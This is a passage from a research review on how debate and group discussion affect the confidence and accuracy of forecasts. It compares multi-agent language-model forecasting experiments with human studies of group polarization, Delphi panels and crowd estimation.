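Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 Polymarket questions. They scored calibration separately from discrimination, which is how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that don't. Debate ran for up to two rounds. In the forced-consensus arrangement, agents revised until the forecasts were within 5 points of one another or three rounds had passed.

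| Arrangement | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of successive stages | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| Three independent agents, averaged | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| Planner with specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Forced consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 |

Debate scored 0.011 worse than averaging three independent agents, almost entirely because of weaker discrimination. Its calibration error was the same. Forced consensus worsened the score by 0.016 through weaker discrimination and by 0.006 through poorer calibration. On these figures, deliberation made the forecasts less informative without making them much more overconfident.

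Before the experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted that debate would lower discrimination but improve calibration. Discrimination was lower with debate, but calibration did not improve. Even the first result is tentative, because no difference between arrangements was statistically significant. They estimate that confirming the gap between debate and independent averaging would take roughly 2,000 questions or more.

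The agents also had little to add to what they were given, since they could see the market price but could not search the web. No arrangement beat the market's Brier score of 0.152. In this setting, an agent that moves its forecast away from the market price while deliberating usually makes it less accurate.

On some questions, the panels' estimates moved a long way. The market gave a 59% chance that crude oil would hit a $100 threshold in April, and it did. Independent averaging gave 58%, while debate ended at 12% and forced consensus at 15%. In another case, the market gave an actress an 87% chance of a nomination, which she received. Forced consensus produced an estimate of 35%, while the other four arrangements produced estimates of 83 to 87%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov chose these cases because the arrangements disagreed so much, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

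### When extra length brings new information

Agents in these debates mostly shared information they already had, whereas an agent with a search tool can use extra time to find new facts. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked the probabilities given by two versions of a research agent, DeepForecaster, from early in its research to the end. One version's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. The other version's confidence on the same questions rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, but its score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. On a set of Polymarket questions, scores improved by about 0.03 while confidence rose by only 1.6 percentage points. A rise in confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether the research had improved the forecasts.

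New information also made a difference in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). Ten agents running OpenAI's o3 researched each question separately, and a supervisor then read all ten forecasts and their reasoning. A plain average of the ten had a Brier score of 0.1140. A supervisor that could only read did worse, at 0.1168, partly because it gave too much weight to outliers. One that could also run searches to resolve disagreements scored 0.1125. But the system kept the plain average unless this supervisor was highly confident in its change, so the searches may not account for all of the improvement.

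### Are the forecasts hedged before any debate?

Whether an extremity shift improves forecasts depends on how well calibrated they were before the debate. Suppose a model gives each event in a set an 80% chance, and debate raises every forecast to 92%. If 92% of the events happen, the model was initially hedging (staying closer to 50% than its evidence justified), and the shift improves its Brier score from 0.088 to 0.074. If only 80% happen, the shift makes the model overconfident.

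Alur and colleagues conclude that language models hedge. They found that multiplying the log-odds of their averaged forecasts by √3 improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The correction moves 60% to 67%, 80% to 92% and 90% to 98%, much like the extremizing that researchers apply to human forecasts. In one example, o3 reasoned that a swimming record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then trimmed its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge". Their other example, a 60% forecast that a bond index would rise, is less convincing because such rises had happened about 61% of the time.

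A year later, Yuan and colleagues applied the same correction to a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The newer model may hedge less, but the two tests also used different questions, and the earlier one adjusted an average of ten forecasts while the later one adjusted single forecasts. Averaging pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle, so an average can need pushing towards 0 or 1 even if the individual forecasts don't.

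*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. Qwen-32B was close to certain about events that happened half the time. But two Claude Sonnet models were underconfident when prompted to write the prediction as a story, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

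The agents in Li and colleagues' first version also made forecasts far from 50%, by 36 points on average, whether or not they shared all their documents. Calibrated forecasts that extreme would be on the right side of 50% in 86% of cases, but the forecasts from InfoDelphi's two-round panel of GPT-5.4 mini agents were on the right side in only 78%. If debate had pushed these forecasts even further from 50%, it would have made them worse unless it also improved their accuracy.

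The correction in the revised version therefore pulls forecasts towards 30%, and does so more strongly for those above 30% than for those below. It turns an average forecast of 90% into 60%, whereas Alur and colleagues' correction would turn it into 98%. In Schneider and Schramm's experiment, forecasts were already roughly calibrated in round 1, so neither kind of correction could improve them much.

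## Do groups become more extreme through discussion?

After discussion, like-minded groups tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. This tendency, called group polarization, is the main reason to expect a panel of language models to make more extreme estimates as it deliberates. In humans, the evidence is extensive for attitudes and risky choices but much more limited for probability estimates, and little of this research directly examines how the shift depends on the length of a discussion.

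### From the risky shift to group polarization

The research began with Stoner's *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961), an MIT master's thesis. Participants advised an imaginary person choosing between a safe option with a moderately good outcome and a risky one that could turn out very well. They recommended considerably more risk after a group discussion than before it.

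Researchers called the tendency of groups to favour riskier choices after discussion the risky shift, but the name was too narrow. In 1972, Myers and Arenson showed that discussion strengthens whichever inclination a group starts with, so a group that leans towards caution becomes more cautious. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) write that more than 200 studies have found this result.

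In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same effect in political attitudes. French students rated statements about Charles de Gaulle and about Americans, discussed them until their group agreed on a rating, and then rated them again alone. Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology* says the sample was 140 male secondary-school students. The students were mildly favorable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavorable to Americans at first, and discussion strengthened both attitudes.

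*Group-Induced Extremization*, a review from the early 1970s by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, compiled ten studies of this kind. The table shows five results on seven-point scales, where the most extreme rating is 3 points from neutral. The first two are from Moscovici and Zavalloni, the third is from a 1969 study by Doise, and the last two are from a 1971 study by Fraser, Gouge and Billig.

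| What groups discussed | Average distance from neutral before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Gaulle | 0.90 | 1.18 | 0.28 |
| Americans | 0.61 | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| The participants' own group | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Dilemmas on which most people favored risk | 1.58 | 2.33 | 0.75 |
| Dilemmas on which most people favored caution | 1.27 | 1.45 | 0.18 |

The shifts averaged about 0.4 points, and the last one was too small to distinguish from chance. Discussion noticeably changed these groups' views but did not make moderates extreme.

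In three of the ten studies, some participants gave ratings twice with no discussion in between, and their ratings did not shift. This condition serves the same purpose as a reflection control.

### When only the average becomes more extreme

A group's average can become more extreme while its members become more moderate. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people who hold positions of +5, +2, +1 and −2. If only the last person moves, from −2 to 0, the group's average rises from 1.5 to 2.0, but the members' average distance from neutral falls from 2.5 to 2.0.

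A group's average probability can become more extreme even when most of its members don't change their estimates. Four agents at 90%, 80%, 70% and 20% average 65%. If the last agent moves to 60%, the average rises to 75%, although none of the other three has become more confident. If the agent moved out of deference, this is herding, but it looks like polarization to anyone who sees only the average.

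Lamm and colleagues argue that minorities giving way to majorities account for a large part of the published effect. Eight of the ten studies required groups to reach a unanimous position, which puts pressure on dissenters. But this pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the shift persisted in the three studies that asked for private ratings after the group had agreed. Brauer and colleagues also found that individual members became more extreme in groups with no opposing minority.

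### Why like-minded groups shift

Psychologists have two main explanations. In the first, Burnstein and Vinokur's persuasive arguments theory, people shift because they hear new reasons for what they already believe. Suppose three people each know two arguments for a proposal and one against it. The arguments for it are all different, but the argument against it is the same. After a full discussion, everyone knows six arguments for the proposal and still only one against it.

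The second explanation is social comparison. People want others to see them as holding the admired view at least as strongly as the average person. When they learn that others share their opinion more than they thought, they move further in the same direction to stay ahead of the average.

A normal discussion reveals arguments and positions together, so experimenters had to separate them to test the effect of each. Burnstein and Vinokur gave participants new arguments without telling them where the other members stood, and opinions still became more extreme. Baron and Roper (1976) and Myers (1978) showed participants other people's positions without any discussion, and opinions again became more extreme. Brauer and colleagues note that most researchers accept both explanations.

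Six good arguments may justify more confidence than two if they are not versions of one another, so a shift caused by new arguments can improve a probability estimate. A shift that happens because members want to be more extreme than the group average has no such justification.

If either explanation is right, the shift should slow as discussion continues. A group eventually runs out of new arguments, and its members need to learn one another's positions only once. Copies of one model with the same documents may run out of new arguments almost immediately. In Ji's debates, a typical argument in round 2 added very little to those in round 1. If new arguments drive the shift, agents with different documents should shift more than agents with identical ones, and their shift would be better justified.

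### When groups do not polarize

A group polarizes only if it already leans toward one side. Lamm and colleagues argue that an evenly split group has no reason to shift, because neither side has a majority to supply more arguments or exert more pressure. Persuasive arguments theory similarly implies that a group has no reason to become more extreme if discussion brings out equally strong new arguments on both sides.

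Whether discussion polarizes a group also depends on the type of question. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (Gabbay, 2019) notes that polarization typically appears on questions that call for judgment, not on mathematics problems with demonstrable answers. Similarly, debate among Batra and colleagues' Qwen agents raised agreement most on moral and policy questions, though agreement can increase without any estimate becoming more extreme.

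Even like-minded groups don't always polarize. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) describe an event in Colorado where liberals moved further left on three political issues after discussing them, while conservatives moved further right. They also describe more recent work in which like-minded groups became less extreme when the discussion had enough structure. A moderator can ask for the missing side of an argument, much as Yang and colleagues gave every agent one argument for its answer and one against.

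Laboratory studies may overstate how often polarization occurs, because many select groups that meet its conditions. Brauer and colleagues formed groups only from students whose ratings fell on the same side of the scale or at its midpoint. In two of the 46 groups in their second study, members who had given neutral ratings took the opposite side when they heard others argue strongly. The experimenters excluded both groups from the analysis because agreement was a precondition for the effect they were studying. A panel of models not screened this way may either polarize or split.

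### Does a longer discussion cause a larger shift?

The typical experiment measures positions once before the discussion and once after it, so it can't show whether the shift grew steadily or happened in the first minute. Brauer and colleagues come closer to an answer by measuring the effect of how often people state their own position, which increases with the length of the discussion, although they did not vary the length itself.

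Repeating an attitude can make it more extreme even without a group discussion. In a 1992 study by Downing, Judd and Brauer, people stated their attitudes on some political issues more often than on others, and the attitudes they stated most often became more extreme.

To test this within groups, Brauer and colleagues had 35 groups of four students talk about political issues such as military spending and public health care. The students met in pairs 15 times. At each meeting, one student spoke about an assigned issue for up to 30 seconds while the other listened, and then they swapped roles. A fixed schedule determined the issues, so that each student stated an opinion on a given issue zero to six times and heard other people's opinions on it zero to five times. The two counts were almost uncorrelated, so the researchers could estimate their effects separately.

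Afterwards, the students rated all the issues on a 29-point scale, where the most extreme ratings were 14 points from neutral. After adjustment for the students' initial views, the ratings were 5.8 points from neutral on the issues they had discussed and 4.8 points on those they had not.

In a second study, groups of three talked more freely for 16 minutes while the experimenter counted how often each person gave an opinion on each issue. Two members had instructions to keep bringing up particular issues, so that speaking and listening would again be largely uncorrelated. Members' average distance from neutral rose from 8.4 to 8.9 points.

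The table shows how much further from neutral a person ended up, in points, for each additional statement made or heard.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Stating one's own opinion once more | +0.09 | +0.29 |
| Hearing someone else's opinion once more | +0.05 (could be chance) | −0.05 (could be chance) |
| Hearing from one more person | +0.21 (borderline) | not estimated |

In both studies, people became more extreme the more often they stated their own view. In the first, a student who spoke about an issue six times ended up about half a point further from neutral than one who never did. Hearing the same view repeatedly had no clear effect, though hearing it from several people may have.

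The second study also tested whether it matters if others reuse a person's arguments. Brauer and colleagues told the third member to reuse the other members' arguments in half of the groups and to avoid doing so in the other half. Each additional statement moved people by 0.44 points when the third member was told to reuse arguments and by 0.14 points when told to avoid it. This difference was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded one group that had almost nothing to say about any of the issues. The two kinds of groups also did not differ detectably in how much they polarized overall, so the evidence that reusing one another's arguments makes groups more extreme is suggestive at best.

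These results give some reason to expect larger shifts from longer discussions, because people have more opportunities to repeat themselves. But the analysis assumed that every repetition has the same effect, so it can't show whether a tenth statement would have less effect than a second, which may well be the case.

In both language model debates and reflection controls, every agent restates its answer in every round, often with its reasoning. If repetition alone makes agents more confident, their confidence will rise in both conditions, and subtracting the control from the debate will remove that effect. The difference correctly measures what the other agents contributed, but to measure how overconfident the panel became through deliberation as a whole, one also has to compare the last round with the first.

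The evidence for such a repetition effect in models is mixed. Models grew more confident with each speech in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, where they also read their opponents' speeches. Confidence did not clearly rise when Harshavardhan's models repeatedly revisited their own answers.

### Betting on football games

Most of this research measured attitudes or choices, which have no correct answer to score against. Only one of the ten studies in the review by Lamm and colleagues, Doise's 1971 reanalysis of earlier data, used likelihood estimates from 0 to 100%. Group discussion made those estimates more extreme. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* covers eleven further experiments, mostly from West Germany, some of which also examined probability estimates.

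A more recent experiment used bets, which are closer to probabilities than attitudes are. Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, had knowledgeable fans of American football discuss six professional games online in groups of three. The question was whether the favorite would win by more than the point spread, a margin that bookmakers set so that both sides of the bet are about equally likely to win. Each fan had $7, which would go to charity, and could bet any whole-dollar amount of it.

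The experimenters grouped fans who had picked the same team but bet different amounts. The groups chatted for 20 to 30 minutes, and members could then change their bets but not their team. The analysis covers the 160 groups whose members all settled on the same amount.

| Groups | Average change in bet |
|---|---|
| Betting on the favorite | +$1.44 |
| Betting on the underdog | +$0.19 (could be chance) |
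| Favorite, initial bets far apart | +$1.82 |
| Favorite, initial bets closer together | +$0.92 |
| Favorite, everyone could message everyone | +$2.10 |
| Favorite, two members could communicate only through the third | +$1.07 |

Groups that backed the favorite became clearly bolder, while those that backed the underdog did not. This difference is hard to explain with either standard account. If groups become bolder by sharing new arguments, both should have done so, since fans of either side should have had new arguments to share. A social norm in favor of boldness should also have raised both kinds of bet. The underdog groups also serve as a rough control. They chatted for as long as the others but hardly changed their bets, so time spent thinking about a bet is not enough to explain the increase.

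To explain the result, Gabbay and colleagues distinguish the bet from the belief behind it. If p is the probability that a bet wins and α measures how much a person dislikes risk, the best amount to bet is

w = (2p − 1) / [8αp(1 − p)]

With the α used to illustrate the formula, a bet of $0 corresponds to a belief of 50%, $3.50 to about 70% and $7 to about 80%. A fan who bets $3.50 is halfway in dollars between fans who bet $0 and $7, but is much closer in belief to the one who bets $7. These two therefore agree more easily, settle on about $5.25, and persuade the third to join them.

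They suggest that fans in the underdog groups discussed the easier question of who would win the game. Someone who bets that the underdog will beat the spread may still expect it to lose, so arguments about the winner don't all support the bet. A panel of models asked about a precise threshold might likewise discuss a simpler, related question.

The formula can also roughly convert the shift in bets into a shift in probability. The groups' initial bets averaged about $3.50, and an increase of $1.44 corresponds to a move from about 70% to 75%. With the lower value of α in Gabbay's 2019 paper, the move is from about 61% to 65%. Either way, half an hour of discussion moved the implied probability by only 4 or 5 points. Some of that may reflect a greater willingness to gamble with charity money rather than greater confidence.

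The shift probably did not improve accuracy. The spread makes each side about equally likely to win, so fans with no special insight should put their chances close to 50%, and discussion moved the favorite groups further from that. But six games are far too few to measure calibration, however many groups bet on them.

This explanation depends on a curved relationship between bets and beliefs. If agents state and argue about probabilities directly, 70% is halfway between 60% and 80%, so the mechanism gives them no reason to become more extreme. The other results may be more relevant. The shift was about twice as large when everyone could communicate with everyone, and Bertalanič and Fortuna similarly found that agents agreed more when they read more of the others' answers.

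### Groups of language models

An early test found that like-minded groups of models could become more accurate. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) had models play Democrats or Republicans and answer eight factual questions on politically charged subjects, such as the unemployment rate. Each agent gave three estimates, and before the second and third it saw the average estimate of four others from its own party.

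With GPT-3.5 agents that had detailed biographies and gave no reasoning, the error in the group's average estimate fell by 7.6% of the true value. When the agents reasoned step by step, it fell by only 1.1%, which could be due to chance. Results for a second model, Vicuna, were mixed, and the error rose when its agents had detailed biographies and reasoned step by step. In the human experiment that Chuang and colleagues copied, the error fell by 33%.

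Both models are now very old, and the agents exchanged only numbers, so they could not persuade each other with arguments. The human result still shows that people who share a political bias can move closer to the truth when they learn what others on their own side think. One reason is that people whose first estimates are accurate tend to change them less, which pulls the average towards the truth.

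Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, tested for polarization directly, in a setting based on Moscovici and Zavalloni's study. Four agents began with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, so the group leaned positive. They discussed a question until they agreed, and then each gave its own rating. The experiment used three models and covered 24 combinations of model and prompt wording.

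The groups did not polarize. On average, the final ratings were 0.09 points lower than the initial ones, with a margin of error of roughly 0.24 points. This range excludes shifts as large as the 0.28 and 0.48 points that Moscovici and Zavalloni found on the same scale. In 21 of the 24 runs, the group's average ended between 1 and 2, close to where it had started.

This result is less certain than the margin of error suggests, because the wording of the prompt seems to affect how strongly agents compromise. With one version of the agents' profiles, the average shift was −0.44. In twelve earlier trial runs with the same initial ratings, the agreed position moved 0.58 points towards the center. None of these variations produced polarization.

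Liu and colleagues then added one sentence to every agent's profile, based on various theories of why groups polarize, and compared the outcome with that of the unmodified groups.

| Added instruction | Effect on the final rating | Speaking turns (2.5 without it) |
|---|---|---|
| Be more easily convinced by new arguments | +0.19 (uncertain) | 2.3 |
| Say what you think instead of settling in the middle | +0.09 (uncertain) | 6.2 |
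| Treat this as a question of fact | −0.03 (uncertain) | 2.8 |
| Care about the question | −0.08 (uncertain) | 3.8 |
| Avoid being the one who holds the group up | −0.23 | 2.3 |

Asking agents to say what they really thought made discussions two and a half times as long without clearly making the groups more extreme. This is the closest the experiment comes to a test of length, but the sentence that lengthened the discussions also included an instruction not to compromise, so the two effects can't be separated. The estimate is also imprecise. Given how much the results varied, the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.15 to +0.33 points, and an increase near the upper end would be as large as the human shift on de Gaulle.

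The unmodified discussions were also very short. If a speaking turn is one message from one agent, the groups typically agreed before all four members had spoken. According to persuasive arguments theory, groups polarize because their members exchange arguments, and these groups had little opportunity to do so. The instruction that made agents more receptive to new arguments had the largest positive estimate, but this could be due to chance.

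Only the instruction not to hold up the group had a clear effect, moving the final ratings towards the center. Conformity moves members towards wherever the group is settling, so it does not always make a group more extreme. These groups settled near the middle of their initial range.

The finding about human groups that carries over best to language models is that minorities tend to adopt the majority's view. In Batra and colleagues' debates, when a group that had split two to one became unanimous, it usually chose the initial majority's answer. When the only possible answers are yes and no, there is no middle position, so a minority that gives in makes the vote more extreme. If three of four agents say yes and the fourth gives in, the yes share rises from 75% to 100%.

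A rating scale allows compromise, and Liu and colleagues' agents mostly compromised. Probabilities also allow it, so the same panel could appear to polarize when it votes but not when it states probabilities.

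## What does discussion do to human confidence and numerical estimates?

Discussion tends to make people more confident and their estimates more alike. Its effect on the accuracy of those estimates depends on who influences whom and whether people share information or only opinions. The experiments in this section resemble multi-agent debate more closely than attitude studies do, because in most of them people give a number, learn what others think and then revise it. Several also include the human equivalent of a reflection control.

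### Explaining a choice raises confidence in it

In *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995), people discussed a decision with others and then made the final choice alone. Two of the three studies used sports predictions. People became more confident after talking, but their predictions became no more accurate. Their confidence was also no better calibrated, and it did not differ more between right and wrong predictions than before.

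Heath and Gonzalez suggest that discussion raises confidence because it forces people to explain their choices. In the third study, people became more confident after building a case for their position with nobody to talk to, though Heath and Gonzalez call this test preliminary. If confidence rose because people collected information from one another, those who met unanimous disagreement should have changed their choice or become less sure of it, but many did neither. The test in the third study is close to the control missing from Prasad and Nguyen's debates.

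Added confidence can also make people less willing to use what they learn later. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes research by Julia Minson on people who made estimates in pairs. The pairs gave too little weight to outside input, and yielding to it would have made their estimates significantly more accurate.

Discussion can raise or lower accuracy. Koriat (2015) had pairs discuss questions that most people get right and questions that most people get wrong. Discussion amplified the existing tendency, raising accuracy on the first kind and lowering it on the second. It did this more strongly than simply taking the more confident member's answer, so something in the conversation added to the effect of confidence. The average over all questions can therefore show a gain or a loss, depending on how many questions of the second kind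 the experimenter included.

### Five estimates of the same number

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) came closer to a debate over several rounds in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and could not talk to the others. Before each revision, students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or only their own previous answer, depending on the question.

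The payments gave participants little reason to conform for its own sake, because they earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth, more for closer estimates, and nothing for agreeing with others.

Estimates barely changed when students saw only their own answers. When students saw other people's answers, their estimates became much less spread out, but the error of the group's combined estimate fell only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates. Students rated their certainty on a six-point scale after the first and fifth estimates, and their certainty rose significantly more when they could see the others' answers.

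Lorenz and colleagues conclude that convergence boosts confidence without improving accuracy. That is right about the group's combined estimate but misleading about its members, because of an identity that they use themselves:

error of the average = average individual error − spread

Error here means squared distance from the truth, and spread means the variance of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 110 and 170, for an average of 110. If everyone moves halfway to that average, the average stays at 110, but the typical guess gets much closer to the truth.

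| | Estimates | Error of the average | Average individual error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70, 90, 110, 170 | 100 | 1,500 | 1,400 |
| After | 90, 100, 110, 140 | 100 | 450 | 350 |

If the spread falls and the average is no worse, individual errors must fall too. Simon Farrell's 2011 reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed that they did. The students were rating their own estimates, so they had some reason to feel more certain. It is unclear how much more certain they should have felt, because a six-point scale can't be compared with how often estimates are right.

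An outside reader is in a worse position than the students. If the four people had moved nine tenths of the way to their average, their guesses would range from 106 to 116, and a reader who took that range as a measure of uncertainty would rule out the true value.

The same identity holds for probabilities. The Brier score of a panel's average forecast equals the agents' average Brier score minus the variance of their forecasts. If the agents converge without changing the average forecast, their average score improves but the panel's score stays the same. An experiment that scores individual agents before and after a debate can therefore find an improvement that a user would have got by averaging the round-1 answers.

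### When other people's numbers help

In a larger experiment, the combined estimate did improve. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, describes a study with Devon Brackbill in which 1,360 people recruited online estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. Each person gave one independent estimate and revised it twice. Most were in networks of 40 and saw the average estimate of the people they were linked to. The others revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

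In 13 of the networks, everyone had the same number of links. The table compares their change from round 1 to round 3 with that of the control groups.

| | Equal links | No information about others |
|---|---|---|
| Spread (standard deviation) | −43% | −3% |
| Average individual error | −23% | −3% |
| Error of the group's median | −12% | no clear change |
| Error of the group's average | −10% | no clear change |

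The spread of the estimates shrank far more than the error of their average, so most of the added agreement did not reflect greater accuracy. But the average did improve, and the control groups show that a second and third look alone would not have been enough to produce that improvement.

As in the human experiment that Chuang and colleagues copied, it improved because people who were further from the truth revised more. Becker models each revision as

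new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of the estimates seen

where α is the weight a person puts on their own view. If α is the same for everyone in such a network, the group converges without its average changing. Suppose instead that the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 140 and 160, an average of 130. The first moves a tenth of the way to 130 and the other two move halfway. Their guesses become 94, 135 and 145, and the average falls to about 125.

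In another 13 networks, one randomly chosen person had many more links than anyone else. The average estimate moved towards that person's, which made it more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others. A panel in which every agent reads the same lead agent has a similar structure.

Becker argues that the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues was too small to detect an improvement of the expected size. A later reanalysis of four datasets with 2,885 people, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022), found that the effect of social influence depends on both the structure of the network and how the first estimates are distributed.

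Language models may benefit less from this process, because it works only if agents with better answers are less willing to change them. In Ji's debates, confidence had little to do with correctness, and in Bertalanič and Fortuna's, agents were only slightly more confident when right than when wrong. Hao and colleagues found that agents adopted right answers somewhat more often than they abandoned them, but this did not improve the majority vote.

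### One minute of conversation

People in those two experiments saw numbers without reasons, whereas participants in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) talked to each other. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people answered eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

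Individual error fell by 31% on the questions that groups discussed. On the questions they did not discuss, the error of the averaged estimates fell by less than 3%, so answering a second time explains little of the improvement. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups gave about half the error of averaging 1,400 people's first answers.

But a single group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the plain average of its five members' first answers. The agreed answers were more accurate only when Navajas and colleagues averaged them across several groups. Discussion had made members of the same group more alike and different groups less alike, which the researchers connect with group polarization. Some groups ended too high and others too low, so averaging across groups cancelled part of the error. Averaging revised estimates from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging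 the same number of estimates from people who had shared groups.

For a fixed budget, this favours several short, separate discussions over one long one. The benefit should be smaller for language models, because panels made up of copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't cancel.

Sharing reasons seems to have mattered more than combining numbers. The agreed answers were more accurate than those from seven simple rules for combining the first estimates, such as taking the median or weighting people by confidence. When 100 students repeated the experiment in a laboratory, they rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" highest of the suggested descriptions, at 7.7 out of 10.

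Minson and colleagues (2011) found that pairs who reached a joint estimate through discussion gained more accuracy than pairs who only traded numerical bids. People also yielded more, and gained more accuracy, when they asked about the basis of a partner's estimate than when they explained their own. This fits Heath and Gonzalez's account, in which explaining a judgment makes people more confident in it. But long-term dance partners who both overrated their performances were no more accurate after discussing their scores.

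### What happens over further rounds

The best human evidence on deliberation length comes from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed to collect expert opinion. Participants answer anonymously in rounds, and between rounds an organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers. The group's estimate is the median of the final answers rather than a negotiated consensus. Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of dominant members and the pressure to conform.

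Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tested the procedure on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, and between rounds they saw the median answer and the range containing the middle half. From round 1 to round 2, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80.

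The answers converged more than they improved. In round 1, groups with a narrower spread of answers had smaller errors on average, so agreement was a useful sign of accuracy. In round 2, the same spread went with a larger error than in round 1, and Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much. Even the spread of round-1 answers understated the uncertainty. When two groups of students gave ranges instead of single numbers, combining their ranges produced a distribution about three times as wide as the spread of their best guesses.

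Convergence alone can't improve a median, because the median stays where it is if everyone moves towards it and nobody crosses it. Dalkey found that people who kept their answers had been more accurate in round 1 than those who changed them, and Becker found much the same half a century later. Answers in Dalkey's study moved mainly towards the median but also slightly towards the truth, and Dalkey could not explain the shift towards the truth.

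Three of the experiments included a third round. Each group answered 20 questions, and the table omits questions where the median's accuracy did not change.

| What the group saw | Round 2: better | Round 2: worse | Round 3: better | Round 3: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary before both rounds, first group | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Summary before both rounds, second group | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Summary before both rounds, plus reasons before round 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
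| Nothing before round 2 (a day later), summary before round 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Nothing before round 2 (half an hour later), summary before round 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

The bottom two rows work like a control for reflection. Without a summary, a second attempt improved 13 medians and worsened 16. In the top two rows, the third round did not change the accuracy of 26 of 40 medians, compared with 19 in the second. A third round of plain summaries shows no sign of harm, but fewer medians changed in accuracy, so there was less opportunity for improvement.

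The third round looks worse in the group that also read reasons. In a separate four-round run, in which reasons were also shared, answers were most accurate in round 2 and then got worse. Neither result is strong, because a split of four to eight could easily be chance and the four-round run had no comparison group without reasons.

This seems to conflict with the Buenos Aires experiment, where arguments helped, and with Li and colleagues' finding that language model agents needed to exchange reasoning to improve their forecasts. The kind of information exchanged may explain the difference. Dalkey's students could not look anything up, and the reasons they read were more opinions. Dalkey expected quickly diminishing returns from "piling opinion on opinion" and thought hard facts might work differently. Li and colleagues' agents each had documents that the others lacked.

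Longer thought did not help Dalkey's students much either. Their average error was lowest with about 30 seconds per question, and higher with 15 seconds, one minute or two minutes. The 30-second optimum applies to guesses about almanac facts and probably not to harder problems.

The spread of a group's estimates keeps narrowing whether or not they become more accurate. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reports that it usually narrows with every round. A group that stops when its members agree is therefore relying on agreement that more rounds tend to produce regardless of accuracy.

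The RAND report also describes a study by Robert Campbell that used real forecasts of 16 economic indicators. After four rounds, Delphi groups had forecast 13 of the indicators more accurately than groups that worked however they liked, and two less accurately. When two Delphi groups then met face to face to discuss some of the indicators, their forecasts got worse in seven of nine cases.

The review *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), by Gene Rowe and George Wright, found that Delphi groups beat a statistical combination of individual answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Delphi did not consistently beat other structured procedures. These counts support controlled feedback, but they don't show how many rounds are best.

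Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique also published by RAND. The early experiments are limited because they used small groups and measured errors in quantities, not the calibration of probabilities.

### Forecasting teams and extremizing

The Good Judgment Project tested how discussion affects probability estimates for real events. Its volunteers forecast geopolitical questions in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011. The organisers assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to teams that shared information and discussed their reasons online, and scored the forecasts against what happened. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in *Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament* (2014) that working in teams improved both calibration and discrimination.

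This result is strong evidence against the idea that discussion always makes people overconfident. Unlike participants in Heath and Gonzalez's studies, team members could look for news and update their forecasts as events unfolded, and they knew that their accuracy would be scored. These differences could matter. Because new information arrived over time, the result also doesn't show what happens when a team keeps discussing the same evidence.

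The project also had to combine its volunteers' forecasts, and the plain average was usually too close to 50%. Extremizing pushes the average back out, often by multiplying its log-odds by a factor a greater than 1, as Alur and colleagues did with language models' forecasts. This turns an average of p into

pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

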